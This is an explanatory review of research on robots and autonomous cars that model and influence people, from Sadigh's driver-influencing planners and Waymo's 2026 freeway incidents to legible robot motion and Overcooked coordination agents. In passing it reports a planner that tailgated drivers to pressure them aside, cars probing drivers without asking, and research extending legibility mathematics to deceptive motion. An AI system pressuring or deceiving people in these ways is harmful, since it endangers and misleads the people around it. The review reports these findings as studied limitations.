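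Ten licensed drivers then replaced the simulated one, using a steering wheel and pedals while viewing the road from above. Sadigh reports that they drove significantly slower when the car was planning to slow them down (F(1,160) = 228.54, p < 0.0001). They also moved further towards whichever side the car's reward favoured. At the intersection, significantly more of them went first when the car was planning to let them through.

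People moved in the predicted direction, but their speeds and paths did not match those of the model's ideal driver. This is good evidence that a model built from five features and one person's driving is enough to influence other people in a simulator, where nobody can get hurt and only one other car matters. It is much weaker evidence that the car could rely on a given driver to brake by a given amount. *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018), an extended version of the work, also found that the car was more efficient when it planned this way than when it treated the driver as a moving obstacle.

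### Nudging to find out who is paying attention

In the merging example, the car earns 3 if the driver slows to 25. If the driver is looking at a phone and stays at 30, the same merge earns 3 − 5 = −2. One set of weights cannot describe both drivers, so *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, 2016) gave the car two models, one for attentive drivers and one for distracted drivers. The car keeps a probability for each model and updates both by Bayes' rule, as with the mug and the plate.

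Watching from its own lane may tell the car very little, because both kinds of driver carry on in much the same way when nothing is happening. The researchers therefore added a term to the car's reward that pays for reduced uncertainty:

r_R = H(b_t) − H(b_t+1) + λ · r_goal

H(b) is the entropy of the car's belief, −Σ b(θ) log b(θ), which is largest when all values of θ are equally likely and zero when the car is certain. The second part, r_goal, is the car's ordinary reward, including its penalty for collisions. λ sets the weight on r_goal.

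Suppose the car thinks the driver is equally likely to be attentive or distracted, an entropy of 1 bit. When the car nudges towards their lane, an attentive driver brakes nine times in ten and a distracted one brakes once in ten. Whether or not the driver brakes, the car becomes 90 per cent sure which kind of driver it is facing. The entropy falls to 0.47 bits, so the nudge gains the car 0.53 bits of information. Staying in its lane gains it no information if both kinds of driver would react to that in the same way.

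With this term, the car probed drivers by nudging towards their lane, braking lightly in front of them, or inching into an intersection. Eight people interacted with it in the simulator, sometimes paying attention to the road and sometimes playing a game on a phone. The car assigned an average probability of 0.66 to "attentive" when drivers were attentive and 0.34 when they were distracted, but these averages combine runs with and without probing. Probing moved the estimate significantly closer to the truth than passive observation did, for both kinds of driver (p < 0.0001). The paper plots the size of this gain over time but doesn't give a single figure for it.

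The researchers made the distracted model roughly, by lowering the attentive model's weight on avoiding collisions. They didn't fit it to anyone on a phone, so its success with real phone users is encouraging. When the driver seemed distracted, the car also adapted by returning to its own lane, braking less sharply in front of them, and stopping or even backing up at the intersection.

These precautions were not always enough. Sadigh writes that the car's ordinary reward function sometimes let it get dangerously close to the other vehicle and even collide with it. Sadigh and colleagues also assumed that a driver's state stays the same during the encounter, though they point out that defensive drivers might turn aggressive when the car probes them. They did not ask participants how they felt about being probed.

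A drawback of the entropy term is that it rewards knowledge whether or not the car can use it. In the example, if the driver is equally likely to be attentive or not, merging blind is worth 0.5 on average. Finding out first and merging only if the driver is attentive is worth 1.5, so the knowledge is worth 1. If being in the lane were worth 6 to the car instead of 3, it should merge whichever driver it faces. The knowledge would then be worth nothing, but the car would still get 0.53 for the nudge. The researchers acknowledge that estimating a driver's state is not the end goal, and they set λ by trial.

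Probing can also help the other driver. In one simulation, the car tested whether the driver alongside wanted to merge into its lane by slowing down and shifting away, because only a driver who wanted to merge would respond by moving over. The driver finished merging sooner, although the car was not rewarded for helping.

### A driver who knows the plan and never bargains

The best-response model assumes that the driver knows what the car is about to do. Sadigh defends this by arguing that the car plans only a short way ahead, so an observant driver can extrapolate its movement. The model also assumes that the driver takes the car's plan as settled, but real drivers sometimes close a gap to keep somebody out. The driver in the example would much prefer the car to stay in its own lane, and might get it to give up the lane change by holding their speed at 30, but the model leaves out that kind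 of reasoning.

In *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2018), Fisac, Bronstein and colleagues, including Sadigh and Dragan, object that the 2016 planner makes the driver a pure follower who adapts to a fixed plan for the car. Conventional planners do the reverse and have the car adapt to a fixed forecast of the driver. The 2018 planner is meant to let the car and driver influence each other over several seconds, which neither earlier approach allows.

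Solving that longer game with realistic vehicle physics would take too much computation, so Fisac and colleagues split the problem. A strategic planner looks five seconds ahead in half-second steps and describes the two cars with four numbers: the distance between them along the road, their difference in speed, and each car's position across the road. These numbers form a grid of about 227,000 situations. The planner works backwards from the last step. For every situation and every action the car might take, it uses the noisily rational formula to calculate how likely the driver is to take each possible action, counting what the driver stands to gain later as well as now. It then records the car's best action in each situation and that situation's value, V.

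Within each half-second, the driver still responds to the car. But they also consider what the car will do in later half-seconds, so they may accelerate now because the car will then drop back.

A tactical planner handles the steering and acceleration for the next half-second, with detailed physics and a simpler model of the interaction. It maximises

r_R(x⁰, u_R⁰, u_H⁰) + … + r_R(x^M, u_R^M, u_H^M) + V(x^M)

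where M is the last step of the short plan. The final term steers the car towards situations that are promising in the longer game.

Fisac and colleagues compared this hierarchy with the tactical planner alone, using a simulated human driver on a two-lane highway. When the car started in the other lane, behind the human driver, the tactical planner overtook but never merged, while the hierarchical planner did both. When both cars started in the same lane, the tactical planner accelerated, braked and stayed behind, while the hierarchical planner overtook.

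The extra foresight alone might explain this, so the researchers gave the tactical planner a two-second horizon and several different starting plans. It still failed to overtake. When a driver held a steady 24 metres per second, the planner kept predicting that they would speed up out of its way, and then had to brake abruptly. Its mistaken assumption that drivers accommodate the car's plan in advance did more harm than its short horizon.

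Fisac and colleagues left the formula for how the driver's response shifts with the car's plan out of their main experiments. When they included it, the hierarchical car tried to merge before it had passed the driver, and the two collided. The car was also more cautious when the rationality parameter β was lower, meaning lower confidence in the model of the driver. It overtook at β = 1 and stayed behind below 0.3, because a more erratic driver might do something dangerous.

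A car that reasons about bargaining can still behave aggressively. One version of the planner began by tailgating the driver ahead to pressure them into changing lanes, and went round only if they didn't move over. Fisac and colleagues reply that the designer can write comfort and courtesy into the car's reward. A more basic limit of their tests is that the simulated human driver was itself an optimiser that correctly predicted the car's next half-second. *Solution Concepts in Hierarchical Games under Bounded Rationality* (2020) argues more generally that planners of this kind need evidence that their solutions match how people really drive.

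The computation also grows exponentially with the number of vehicles, so Fisac and colleagues considered only one other driver. In *Hierarchical Game-Based Multi-Agent Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), Liu, Wan and colleagues have the car pick out the few road users who matter most and play the game with them. They aimed to reduce the needless waiting that occurs when a car deals with other road users one at a time, and they tested the method in simulated intersections.

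### Whose caution pays for the merge

A car that plans in this way benefits from drivers who brake readily, so it will tend to cut in on considerate people and wait for stubborn ones. Dragan and others raised a version of this objection to their own line of work in *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2018). They observe that selfishness did little harm while cars stayed out of everyone's way, but once cars could predict people's reactions, they began cutting people off and inching forward at intersections to go first.

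Sun and colleagues' remedy is to charge the car for the inconvenience it causes. They work with costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed:

C_R = C_self + λ_c · max{0, C_H − C_alt}

C_self covers the car's own safety and progress. C_H is the driver's cost given what the car does, and C_alt is what that cost would have been in an alternative situation. The car is penalized for making the driver worse off than in that alternative but gets no reward for making them better off. In simulated lane changes, a larger λ_c led the car to leave a bigger gap as it merged, and when the driver was going faster, it merged behind them. When turning left across the driver's path, it waited in the middle of the intersection until they had passed.

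How a courteous car behaves can depend on the alternative its behaviour is compared with. Sun and colleagues consider three: the car isn't there, it does everything it can for the other driver, or it keeps doing what it was doing. Suppose a person wants to turn right in front of a car coming from their left. Compared with either of the first two alternatives, a courteous car slows down and lets them go. Compared with the third, it carries on, because the person would have had to wait anyway. Someone therefore has to decide what drivers are entitled to expect before the formula can determine how the car should behave.

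λ_c raises a similar question. Sun and colleagues suggest learning it from human driving, or setting it higher than people do, particularly when the car has no passengers. They found that a courtesy term brought predicted paths closer to those of real drivers in a set of traffic recordings, so people seem to give some weight to each other's convenience. But the car still measures inconvenience with its model of the driver. If it underestimates how much somebody minds braking, it will cut in on them and count that as courteous.

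### Robotaxis in late 2026

Sadigh (2020), in *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, complained that the driverless-car industry commonly treated people as moving obstacles. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in 13 areas of the United States, has since published detailed models of human drivers, though it uses them as a standard for judging its cars. In June 2026, it introduced ReD (Reference Driver), a virtual driver that represents a careful and competent person trying to avoid a crash (Waymo, 2026). Waymo can compare how ReD and its own driving software respond to a simulated conflict.

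*Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2025) describes the research by Delft University of Technology and Waymo behind ReD. The virtual driver estimates another car's distance and speed from how large it looks and how fast it grows. It simulates several paths that the car might take, giving more weight to lawful ones until the car breaks a rule. A measure of surprise builds up as events depart from the virtual driver's goals and predictions, and at a threshold the virtual driver makes a new plan. In one example, the car ahead brakes hard and the virtual driver starts slowing 1.4 seconds later, after simulated delays of 0.6 seconds for noticing, 0.6 for deciding and 0.2 for moving its foot.

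The researchers compared the model with people in three kinds of conflict: a car braking ahead, an oncoming car crossing into the driver's lane, and a car turning right without yielding. The model also reproduced people's failures. When an oncoming car headed straight for them at a shallow angle, most people in a driving simulator crashed, and the model crashed in 82 per cent of its runs. Letting it consider ten times as many plans lowered this to 52 per cent. A robotaxi that matches such a driver has done as well as could be expected of a person, but it can still crash in some conflicts.

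ReD has to predict what another driver will do, but in these tests the other car never reacts to it. The comparison covers how well ReD responds to another driver's mistake and doesn't include negotiating for a gap. Waymo thinks the approach could extend to interactions between road users.

Stalled cars are closer to the problem Sadigh set out to solve. Waymo has reported that one of its cars got stuck at an intersection because drivers on the other road never came to a full stop. The car treated their rolling forward as a sign that they wanted to go first, so it kept waiting. It failed to read their intentions, since a driver who creeps up to a junction may be willing to yield. The car could have inched forward to find out whether they would.

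On 6 November 2026, a driverless Waymo did edge forward. The California Highway Patrol was holding back traffic on Interstate 280 while officers cleared debris, a routine procedure called a traffic break. Potter's *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars* reports that the car approached the stopped line, moved towards an opening near the patrol cars and hesitated. The officers closed the gap, and the car moved back into its lane.

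This also looks like a misreading of intentions. A model in which drivers have preferences about speed, lanes and collisions would represent the patrol cars as slow vehicles with space beside them, even though the officers were there to keep everybody back. But we can't tell from the video whether the software failed to recognise a traffic break or recognised one and misjudged what it required.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways that month, calling its cars an "imminent hazard" (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). Campbell (2026), in *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*, links the decision to the attempt to pass the Highway Patrol. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* links it to robotaxis that drove through construction zones. Waymo then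 stopped freeway rides everywhere, having offered them in five of its areas: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

Driving into a construction zone is mostly a failure to recognise cones, signs and closed lanes. A better model of people's goals would not help the car much, except where a worker is directing traffic by hand or the cars ahead are all moving over for a reason.

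Waymo's own injury figures are much more favourable. The company analysed more than 270 million driverless miles, up to the end of June 2026, and estimates that at least 841 people avoided injuries they would otherwise have suffered.

The estimate is evidence that the cars are safe around people, but they could still be bad at negotiating with other drivers. A car that always gave way would injure few people but hold up the traffic behind it. We could better judge how well robotaxis read other drivers if we knew how often they wait when somebody is trying to let them in, and how often people have to brake hard after a robotaxi moves in front of them.

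## A person and a robot guessing each other's goals

Sadigh's planner assumed that other drivers could tell what the car was about to do. Real drivers have to infer this from how the car moves, while the car infers what they want from how they drive. Coordination therefore depends on both guesses. A robot can improve its own guesses by watching the person, and the person's by moving in a way that makes its intentions clear.

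In *Goal Inference Improves Objective and Perceived Performance in Human-Robot Collaboration*, Liu, Hamrick and colleagues (2016) measured what a robot gains by guessing a person's goals. This is the online puzzle experiment that Dragan summarised. It had 234 participants, but the analysis covers only 196, mostly because others failed attention checks. Each puzzle showed five or six targets. The person or the robot could clear some of them alone, but others needed both at once, so whoever arrived first had to wait. Participants clicked on a target to send their avatar to it.

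Each participant played 45 puzzles, 15 with each of the three robots (fixed, reactive and predictive). The reactive robot replanned after each target, and the predictive robot replanned sooner. For half the participants, the software gave the predictive robot the target the person had clicked. For the other half, the robot inferred the target from the avatar's movement, using the same update as for the mug and the plate.

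Teams finished 0.52 seconds faster on average with the reactive robot than with the fixed one. Compared with the reactive robot, the robot that inferred the target saved another 0.47 seconds, and the robot that was told the target saved 0.69. The inferring robot inferred the wrong target about 27 per cent of the time, but it still saved roughly two-thirds as much time as the robot that was told. The person and the robot competed for the same target 18.1 per cent of the time with the fixed robot, 14.6 per cent with the reactive robot and 8.6 per cent with the inferring one.

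Participants liked the predictive robot best and the fixed one least, and their preference for the predictive robot grew as they played. In a survey about trust, fluency and other qualities, they rated the reactive robot 0.72 points above the fixed one on a seven-point scale, and the predictive robot 0.91 points above the reactive one.

These results show that an unreliable guess can still be worth acting on, as long as the robot keeps revising it. They are weaker evidence about how well a robot can read real movement, because software drew the avatar's path as a curve that started off to one side. Liu and colleagues also chose layouts where they expected the reactive and predictive robots to perform differently, so the time savings may not be typical.

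### Predictable motion and legible motion

Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, studied the person's guesses about the robot and distinguished two easily confused properties of its motion. Predictable motion is what an observer who knows the robot's goal expects. Legible motion lets an observer who doesn't know the goal infer it early and correctly. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, compare the difference to handwriting. People write a diary in whatever hand comes naturally, but write more carefully when others have to read it.

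Suppose a robot arm is reaching for the bottle on the right of a pair. The predictable movement is straight towards it, but at first this looks much like a reach for the bottle on the left. If the arm swings out to the right, the movement is less predictable but makes the goal clear sooner.

To calculate how clear, the robot assumes that the observer expects it to keep some cost C low, such as the length of its path. Let V_G(Q) be the lowest possible cost of getting from a point Q to a goal G. When the hand has moved from its start S to Q, the observer's belief is

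P(G | path so far) ∝ P(G) · exp(−[C(S→Q) + V_G(Q) − V_G(S)])

The expression in square brackets is the size of the detour, meaning the extra cost of reaching G after this beginning rather than by the best route from the start. The bigger the detour a goal implies, the less probable the observer considers that goal. This is the noisily rational model with the roles reversed, since the robot's behaviour is now being explained.

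The legibility score averages the probability of the true goal, G*, over the movement:

legibility = Σ f(t) · P(G* | path up to t) / Σ f(t), with f(t) = T − t

T is the duration of the movement, so early moments count for more than late ones.

In this example, the hand starts 40 centimetres back from the bottles, midway between them. The bottles are 20 centimetres apart, and every 5 centimetres of path adds 1 to its cost. The direct path runs straight to the right-hand bottle. The wide path is 10 centimetres right of centre at 10 centimetres forward and 15 centimetres right of centre at 20 and 30 centimetres forward, then comes back in to the bottle. The table gives the probability that the observer assigns to the right-hand bottle.

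| Distance forward | Direct path | Wide path |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cm | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| 20 cm | 0.71 | 0.91 |
| 30 cm | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| Legibility score | 0.67 | 0.85 |

If the hand reaches these points a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through the movement, their weights are 3, 2 and 1. These weights give the scores in the last row. The wide path is 46.5 centimetres long, and the direct path is 41.2. To an observer who knows the goal, the extra length makes the wide path only about a third as probable as the direct one. The robot has given up some efficiency and predictability to make its goal clear.

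The planner finds such a path by starting with the direct one and making small changes that raise the score. Animators exaggerate movement for the same reason, but nobody programmed the robot to exaggerate. The swing gets wider when the bottles are closer together, because the direct path is then more ambiguous. If the goal is the middle of three bottles in a row, the direct path is the most legible, because a swing to either side would suggest a neighbouring bottle.

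### How soon observers guessed the goal

Dragan and Srinivasa tested the two kinds of motion online with 432 people, using videos of a moving dot, a two-armed robot called HERB and a person whose head was out of the frame. Some participants stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew which of two objects the hand or dot was heading for. A wrong guess scored 0, and a correct one scored more the earlier it came. Legible movements averaged 6.75 points and predictable ones 5.73, while random guessing at random times would have averaged 2.5. The difference between the two kinds of motion was statistically significant but small, with the type of movement explaining about 2 per cent of the variation in scores.

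Other participants imagined and drew the movement they expected, then rated how well the video matched it. Overall, they rated the direct movement 0.8 points higher than the wide one on a seven-point scale, but for HERB the direct movement matched their expectations no better. The researchers then asked five more people how they thought HERB would reach for the object, and got five different answers. One thought its large hand would come in from the side to avoid knocking over the other object. Another expected it to move one joint at a time.

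A serious difficulty for the method is that the legibility score depends on how accurately the robot models what the observer considers efficient. A swing to the right signals the right-hand bottle only to someone who expected a straight reach. An observer who thought the robot always swung right would learn much less from the movement.

A robot can also exaggerate its movements too much. Dragan and Srinivasa's planner used a cost function based on squared speed, which let it keep raising its legibility score by swinging ever wider. They therefore capped the movement's cost and tested seven versions, from the direct path up to a cap of 320, with 297 people. Legibility improved up to a cap of 40 and then levelled off.

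In a follow-up with 90 people, the researchers stopped the video halfway. Viewers were more confident and more often correct with the cap at 40 than with either the direct path or the cap at 320. At 320 they were also more inclined to believe the robot was heading for neither object. The robot's model of the observer could not represent that conclusion, because it divided all the probability between the two goals. The robot that had left the kettle off its list made a similar mistake about a person.

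The follow-up supports a limit on exaggeration, but the right limit depends on the observer and the scene. All of these participants watched videos. Dragan (2015), in *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, also tested the motions in a physical task that people did with a robot, and reports gains in task performance, trust and comfort. The thesis extends the same mathematics to deception, since a robot that can calculate which movement reveals its goal can also calculate which one suggests the wrong goal.

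### Plans whose first steps reveal the rest

Sometimes a person knows a robot's goal but not how it will go about it. Someone clearing a table with a robot knows that everything has to go, and needs to know what the robot will pick up next. Fisac, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Plans that Predict Themselves*, call a plan t-predictable if an observer who knows the goal and has seen the first t actions can infer the remaining ones. With the noisily rational model, the probability of a correct inference is

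P(rest of plan | goal, first t actions) = exp(−β · cost of the rest) / Σ exp(−β · cost of each possible rest)

The sum covers every way of finishing the task from that point. The planner searches for the most probable complete plan, so it can change the ending as well as the beginning.

Suppose β = 1 and a robot can open with either of two moves that cost the same. After the first, the two best ways of finishing cost 8 and 8.2, and the observer predicts the cheaper one with probability 0.55. After the second, they cost 9 and 12, and the probability is 0.95. A planner that only minimizes cost chooses the first move. A 1-predictable planner chooses the second, accepting an extra cost of 1 so that the observer can better predict how the robot will finish.

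In an online test, 200 people watched a robot visit zero, one or two of its targets and then predicted the order of the others. Their accuracy across layouts correlated strongly with the model's forecasts (r = 0.87). After one move, they predicted the 1-predictable robot best. After two, they predicted the 2-predictable robot better than the efficient one, but not significantly better than the 1-predictable one. Some found the 2-predictable robot's opening moves confusing or frustrating. A person working alongside a robot sees every stage of its plan, so a plan that makes sense after two moves can still confuse them after the first.

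Fisac and colleagues then had 14 people work with a real robot that visited five targets projected on the floor. Each participant used a phone to steer a small toy robot to the third, fourth and fifth targets and jam a sensor at each before the larger robot arrived. Participants succeeded significantly more often when the larger robot was 1-predictable than when it took the shortest route, and 12 of the 14 preferred working with the 1-predictable robot. The task was well suited to showing a benefit because participants had to anticipate the order in which the robot would visit the targets. On a task where people can wait to see where the robot goes, being predictable might not justify the longer route.

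A robot could also say what it is going to do. In *Informative Communication of Robot Plans* (2025), participants played an operator who meets a robot in a warehouse corridor and asks what it is doing. The robot described its actions one at a time, starting with those that best distinguished its plan from the alternatives. After it had described a fifth of the plan, about two actions on average, participants identified the plan correctly 85 per cent of the time. Speech avoids the detour, but Fisac and colleagues note that it may not suit a busy factory or the outdoors.

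### Showing how a car drives

A passenger in a driverless car usually knows the destination but may not know whether the car will speed up to merge ahead of another vehicle or brake and merge behind it. Sudden braking can frighten a passenger who doesn't expect it. In *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, Huang, Held and colleagues (2017) had the car teach people its reward function by showing them examples of its driving.

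The car drives normally throughout, without exaggerating, and chooses which situations to show. On an empty motorway, a cautious car and an aggressive one both keep to their lane at the speed limit, so the passenger learns very little from watching them. When another vehicle blocks a merge, the two cars behave differently. The software looks for the examples that would most increase the viewer's belief in the correct reward weights and adds them one at a time, up to ten.

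To choose well, the software needs a model of how people learn from examples. An ideal learner would rule out any set of weights for which the observed path was not exactly the best one. People can't judge paths that precisely, so Huang and colleagues also tried more forgiving models. In some of them, the probability of a set of weights falls gradually as its best path gets further from the observed one:

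P(observed path | θ) ∝ exp(−λ · d)

Here d is the distance between the two paths and λ sets how sharply the viewer distinguishes them. The researchers measured d in three ways: by the difference in reward, by the physical distance between the paths, or by whether the car used the same strategy on both, such as merging ahead or behind.

They then tested how well people who had seen the examples could anticipate the car in new situations. Examples chosen using one of the forgiving models taught people significantly better than those chosen using the ideal-learner model, while the other forgiving models did about as well as the ideal-learner model. The best results came from combining a forgiving model with a rule that the examples must cover every strategy the car uses. A viewer who only sees an aggressive car cut in may not realise that it sometimes brakes and merges behind.

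The method assumes that viewers already know which features the car's objective depends on. *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) gives an example in which they don't. One person watches videos of a car merging and concludes that it is aggressive, while another concludes that it likes changing lanes. More videos of the same kind would make each person surer of their own explanation.

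### Which intention to show in a hallway

In most of these studies, the observers sat and watched. A pedestrian who meets a robot in a corridor has to work out what it will do while walking, and may also be looking at a phone. In September 2026, Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis reported two experiments on this situation, each with 45 participants, in *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*.

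The researchers built a hallway 2 metres wide and 5.8 metres long in a laboratory at the University of Michigan. Participants walked back and forth putting stickers on an easel at each end, while a Stretch robot travelled the other way at up to 0.33 metres per second. They met it head-on six times in each trial. In the first experiment everyone completed five trials, each with a different version of the robot's controller:

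- The destination version signalled which end of the hallway the robot was heading for.
- The fixed-side version signalled that the robot would pass on the left or the right, chosen at random beforehand.
- The adaptive-side version watched the person and signalled the side they seemed less likely to take.
- Social Momentum, an existing method, tracked which way the robot and the person were starting to turn around each other, and moved so as to reinforce it.
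- The baseline version avoided collisions and made no attempt to signal anything.

Participants rated the robot's competence and their own discomfort on nine-point scales. The researchers used the recorded paths to calculate how long before the closest point of each encounter the person and robot were already on course to pass with their centres at least 0.8 metres apart. They also estimated the robot's share of the work of avoiding a collision.

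| Controller | Competence | Discomfort | Seconds of early clearance | Robot's share of avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social Momentum | 5.75 | 2.52 | 1.63 | 0.23 |
| Adaptive side | 5.66 | 2.30 | 1.16 | 0.19 |
| Fixed side | 5.05 | 2.95 | 1.22 | 0.18 |
| Baseline | 5.05 | 2.53 | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| Destination | 4.62 | 3.09 | 0.08 | 0.09 |

Participants judged the two controllers that adapted to them significantly more competent than the other three. They also changed speed less abruptly with the three controllers that signalled a side than with the baseline or the one that signalled its destination. Signalling the destination didn't help because a person in a corridor can already see which way the robot is going. The efficient path to the far end is also the most legible one, so the robot drove straight down the hallway at participants. They complained that it ignored where they were and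 took the same path.

It is harder to say whether people did better because they understood the robot. Participants' answers about whether they could quickly and accurately tell what the robot's goal was did not differ significantly between controllers. Goyal and colleagues added the measure of early clearance after the experiment, and it depends on the robot's path as well as the person's, so a robot that moves aside early will improve it even if the person has understood nothing.

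The fixed-side controller partly separates the explanations. It signalled a side regardless of the person's preference or local custom, and people still walked more smoothly than with the baseline. Early commitment therefore seems to help even when the robot picks the side at random. But participants rated this robot no more competent than the baseline, and some said it didn't adapt to them. They may have rated the adaptive controllers higher as much because the robot accommodated them as because it was easy to read.

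Even with Social Momentum, the robot did less than a quarter of the avoiding. In the block-building study, also in Michigan and with the same type of robot, the robot did more of the avoiding than the people did. The two studies calculate responsibility differently, and people have a stronger reason to step aside when they meet a robot head-on in a narrow hallway than when one is wandering between tables.

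### When people are not paying attention

Goyal and colleagues represent inattention with a number that works like the inverse of β. As it rises, the pedestrian's beliefs about the robot move towards an even split. In the bottle example, doubling it would lower the observer's belief in the right-hand bottle at the 10-centimetre mark from 0.77 to 0.65 for the wide path and from 0.58 to 0.54 for the direct one, so the wide path would still be clearer, but by a smaller margin. This treats a distracted person as someone who sees the whole movement but interprets it badly, although a person looking at a phone may miss the movement altogether.

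For the second experiment, the researchers recruited 45 new people, who listened to a recorded passage through earbuds and answered questions about it on a phone as they walked. The robot used only the adaptive-side, Social Momentum and baseline controllers. These participants walked more slowly than the undistracted participants in the first experiment, at 0.96 metres per second compared with 1.11, and reported about twice the mental demand.

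The researchers had predicted that legible motion would help distracted people more than attentive ones, but the results did not support this. Distracted participants' ratings did not differ significantly between the three controllers, but their movements did. These participants changed speed less abruptly with Social Momentum than with the baseline. They were also on course for a comfortable passing distance 2.35 seconds before the closest point, compared with 1.78 seconds for the adaptive-side controller and 0.81 seconds for the baseline.

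So the robot's movement probably still affected how distracted people walked, even if they didn't form a better opinion of it. With 45 people per group, the experiment may have been too small to detect a moderate change in the benefit, so it can't show that distraction makes no difference to it. The distraction may also have been mild, since 91 per cent of participants answered all the comprehension questions correctly. Both groups were young and on average rated themselves fairly familiar with robotics, so they may have understood the robot's movement more easily than the general public would. The robot also moved at about a third of walking speed, which gave anyone who noticed it late plenty of time to react.

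## Partners in the game Overcooked, trained with and without human data

Most of the robots described so far relied on a model of people that engineers had written or fitted to recordings of human behaviour. A machine might not need such a model if it could learn to cooperate by practising with other machines. Since 2019, researchers have tested this idea in a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, in which two cooks share a kitchen.

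Carroll, Shah, Dragan and colleagues built the simplified game for *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019). The kitchen is a grid, and at each time step a player can move one square, stand still or use whatever is in front of them. The players put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps while the soup cooks, put it on a plate and carry it to a serving counter. Each soup earns both players 20 points, and they try to serve as many as they can before time runs out. They can't talk to each other.

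### Why self-play works in Go but not in a kitchen

Programs trained by self-play have beaten human experts at Go and StarCraft without playing against humans during training. These games are competitive, and in a two-player zero-sum game one player's gain is the other's loss, so one player's mistake can only help the other player.

Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with a small example. A program chooses one of two branches, then a person chooses an outcome within it. In the competitive version, the program expects the person to play well, so it takes the branch where it is sure of at least 3 points. If the person blunders, the program gets 7. In the cooperative version, both players want a high score. The program takes the branch with an 8-point outcome, expecting the person to pick it. If the person picks the other outcome, both get 1, the worst result in the game.

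Suppose the branch it passed over would have given 4 points whatever the person did. If the person picks the 8 with probability p and the 1 otherwise, the program's choice yields 8p + (1 − p) = 1 + 7p points on average. This beats 4 only when p is above 3/7, so the program needs an estimate of p. After practising with a copy of itself, it estimates p as 1. The competitive program is guaranteed its 3 points whatever p is.

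Self-play also leads cooperating agents to settle on private conventions. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, point out that in competitive games an agent's copy keeps looking for weaknesses, which forces the agent to face new strategies. Once two cooperating copies have found a routine that works, neither gains by trying another. In the cooperative card game Hanabi, for example, agents trained together learned to use the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the newest card was playable, which no human partner would immediately understand.

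### Practising with an imitation of people

Carroll and colleagues used five kitchens:

- Cramped Room is so small that the cooks easily get in each other's way.
- Asymmetric Advantages puts the cooks in separate areas, one better placed for filling pots and the other for serving.
- Coordination Ring is a narrow loop, and the cooks block each other unless they go round it in the same direction.
- Forced Coordination gives one cook the onions and plates and the other the pots and the serving counter, so neither can serve a soup alone.
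- Counter Circuit is a loop around a central counter, where passing onions across is quicker than carrying them round.

The researchers recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each kitchen. They used the recordings to train a neural network to predict what a person would do in each situation, a method called behaviour cloning. The network contains no explicit goals or beliefs. For each kitchen, they trained two of these human models on separate sets of games, one as a practice partner and the other as a simulated person for testing.

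The agent trained by self-play and another trained in a population of three did very well with partners like themselves. With the simulated person, they struggled to match the score of the cloned network playing the same role. The agent that had practised with the cloned network did much better, coming closer to the score of a benchmark agent that had practised with the simulated person itself. The benchmark agent scored higher with the same partner, so the simulated person's limited skill can't explain the whole drop in the first two agents' scores.

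Sixty people then played all five kitchens online, each person paired with one type of agent. The agent trained with the human model scored significantly higher overall than the self-play agent (p = 0.01) and the population-trained one (p < 0.01). It beat both in three kitchens and was about level with the better of them in the other two. These results exclude 41 games in which people mostly watched the agent or got in its way. With those games included, its lead over the self-play agent was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06).

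The self-play agent failed mostly because it did not expect ordinary human behaviour. In Asymmetric Advantages it used only the top pot, and it waited for someone to serve from it while the person was filling the other one. In Coordination Ring it expected players to move around the ring in one direction, and it kept colliding with people until they gave way. In Cramped Room it always took the same route to the serving counter, even when a person was standing in it.

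People learned to work around some of these habits, which may be why the human model helped less with real people than with simulated ones. The cloned network never adapts to its partner, so an agent trained with it can't learn to benefit from a partner who does. The network also imitated people very poorly in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, and Carroll and colleagues think this hurt the agent's performance in those layouts.

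They also considered another explanation for their result. The cloned network behaves more erratically than a trained agent, so practising with it may have helped only because the agent encountered more situations, whether or not the network resembled a person.

They thought this unlikely, partly because of a planning program they had tested in two of the kitchens. The program could work out a good joint plan from any situation, including unfamiliar ones, but it still did badly with the simulated person. This seemed to be largely because it planned as if its partner would move as efficiently as possible, and people are slower. But they accepted that practice in a wide enough range of situations might recover most of the lost performance, and suggested training a single agent on many kitchens to find out.

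### Varied partners instead of human data

Two years later, Strouse, McKee and colleagues at DeepMind trained an agent without human data that worked better with people than an agent trained with a human model. They describe the method, Fictitious Co-Play, in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021). They first trained 32 agents separately by self-play, so that each could settle on its own conventions. They saved a copy of each agent before training, when it reached half its final score, and at the end of training. A new agent then practised with all 96 copies. The copies no longer learned, so the new agent had to adapt to them.

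The agent needed the partly trained partners in its training to do well. Paired with a simulated person, it and its partner served an average of 10.6 soups per game, but only 4.7 when the researchers left the partly trained partners out. With an untrained partner, leaving them out cut the average from 8.6 to 1.0. Increasing the number of self-play agents in the training pool from four to 32 raised the average with the simulated person from 8.4 to 10.6, but increasing it to 128 raised the average only to 10.8.

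The researchers then had 114 people play 20 one-minute games each with a variety of agents. Teams with the Fictitious Co-Play agent served significantly more soups than teams with any rival, including an agent trained with a cloned human model (p < 0.001). People also preferred it, although their preference for it over the agent trained with the human model was only just significant (p = 0.047).

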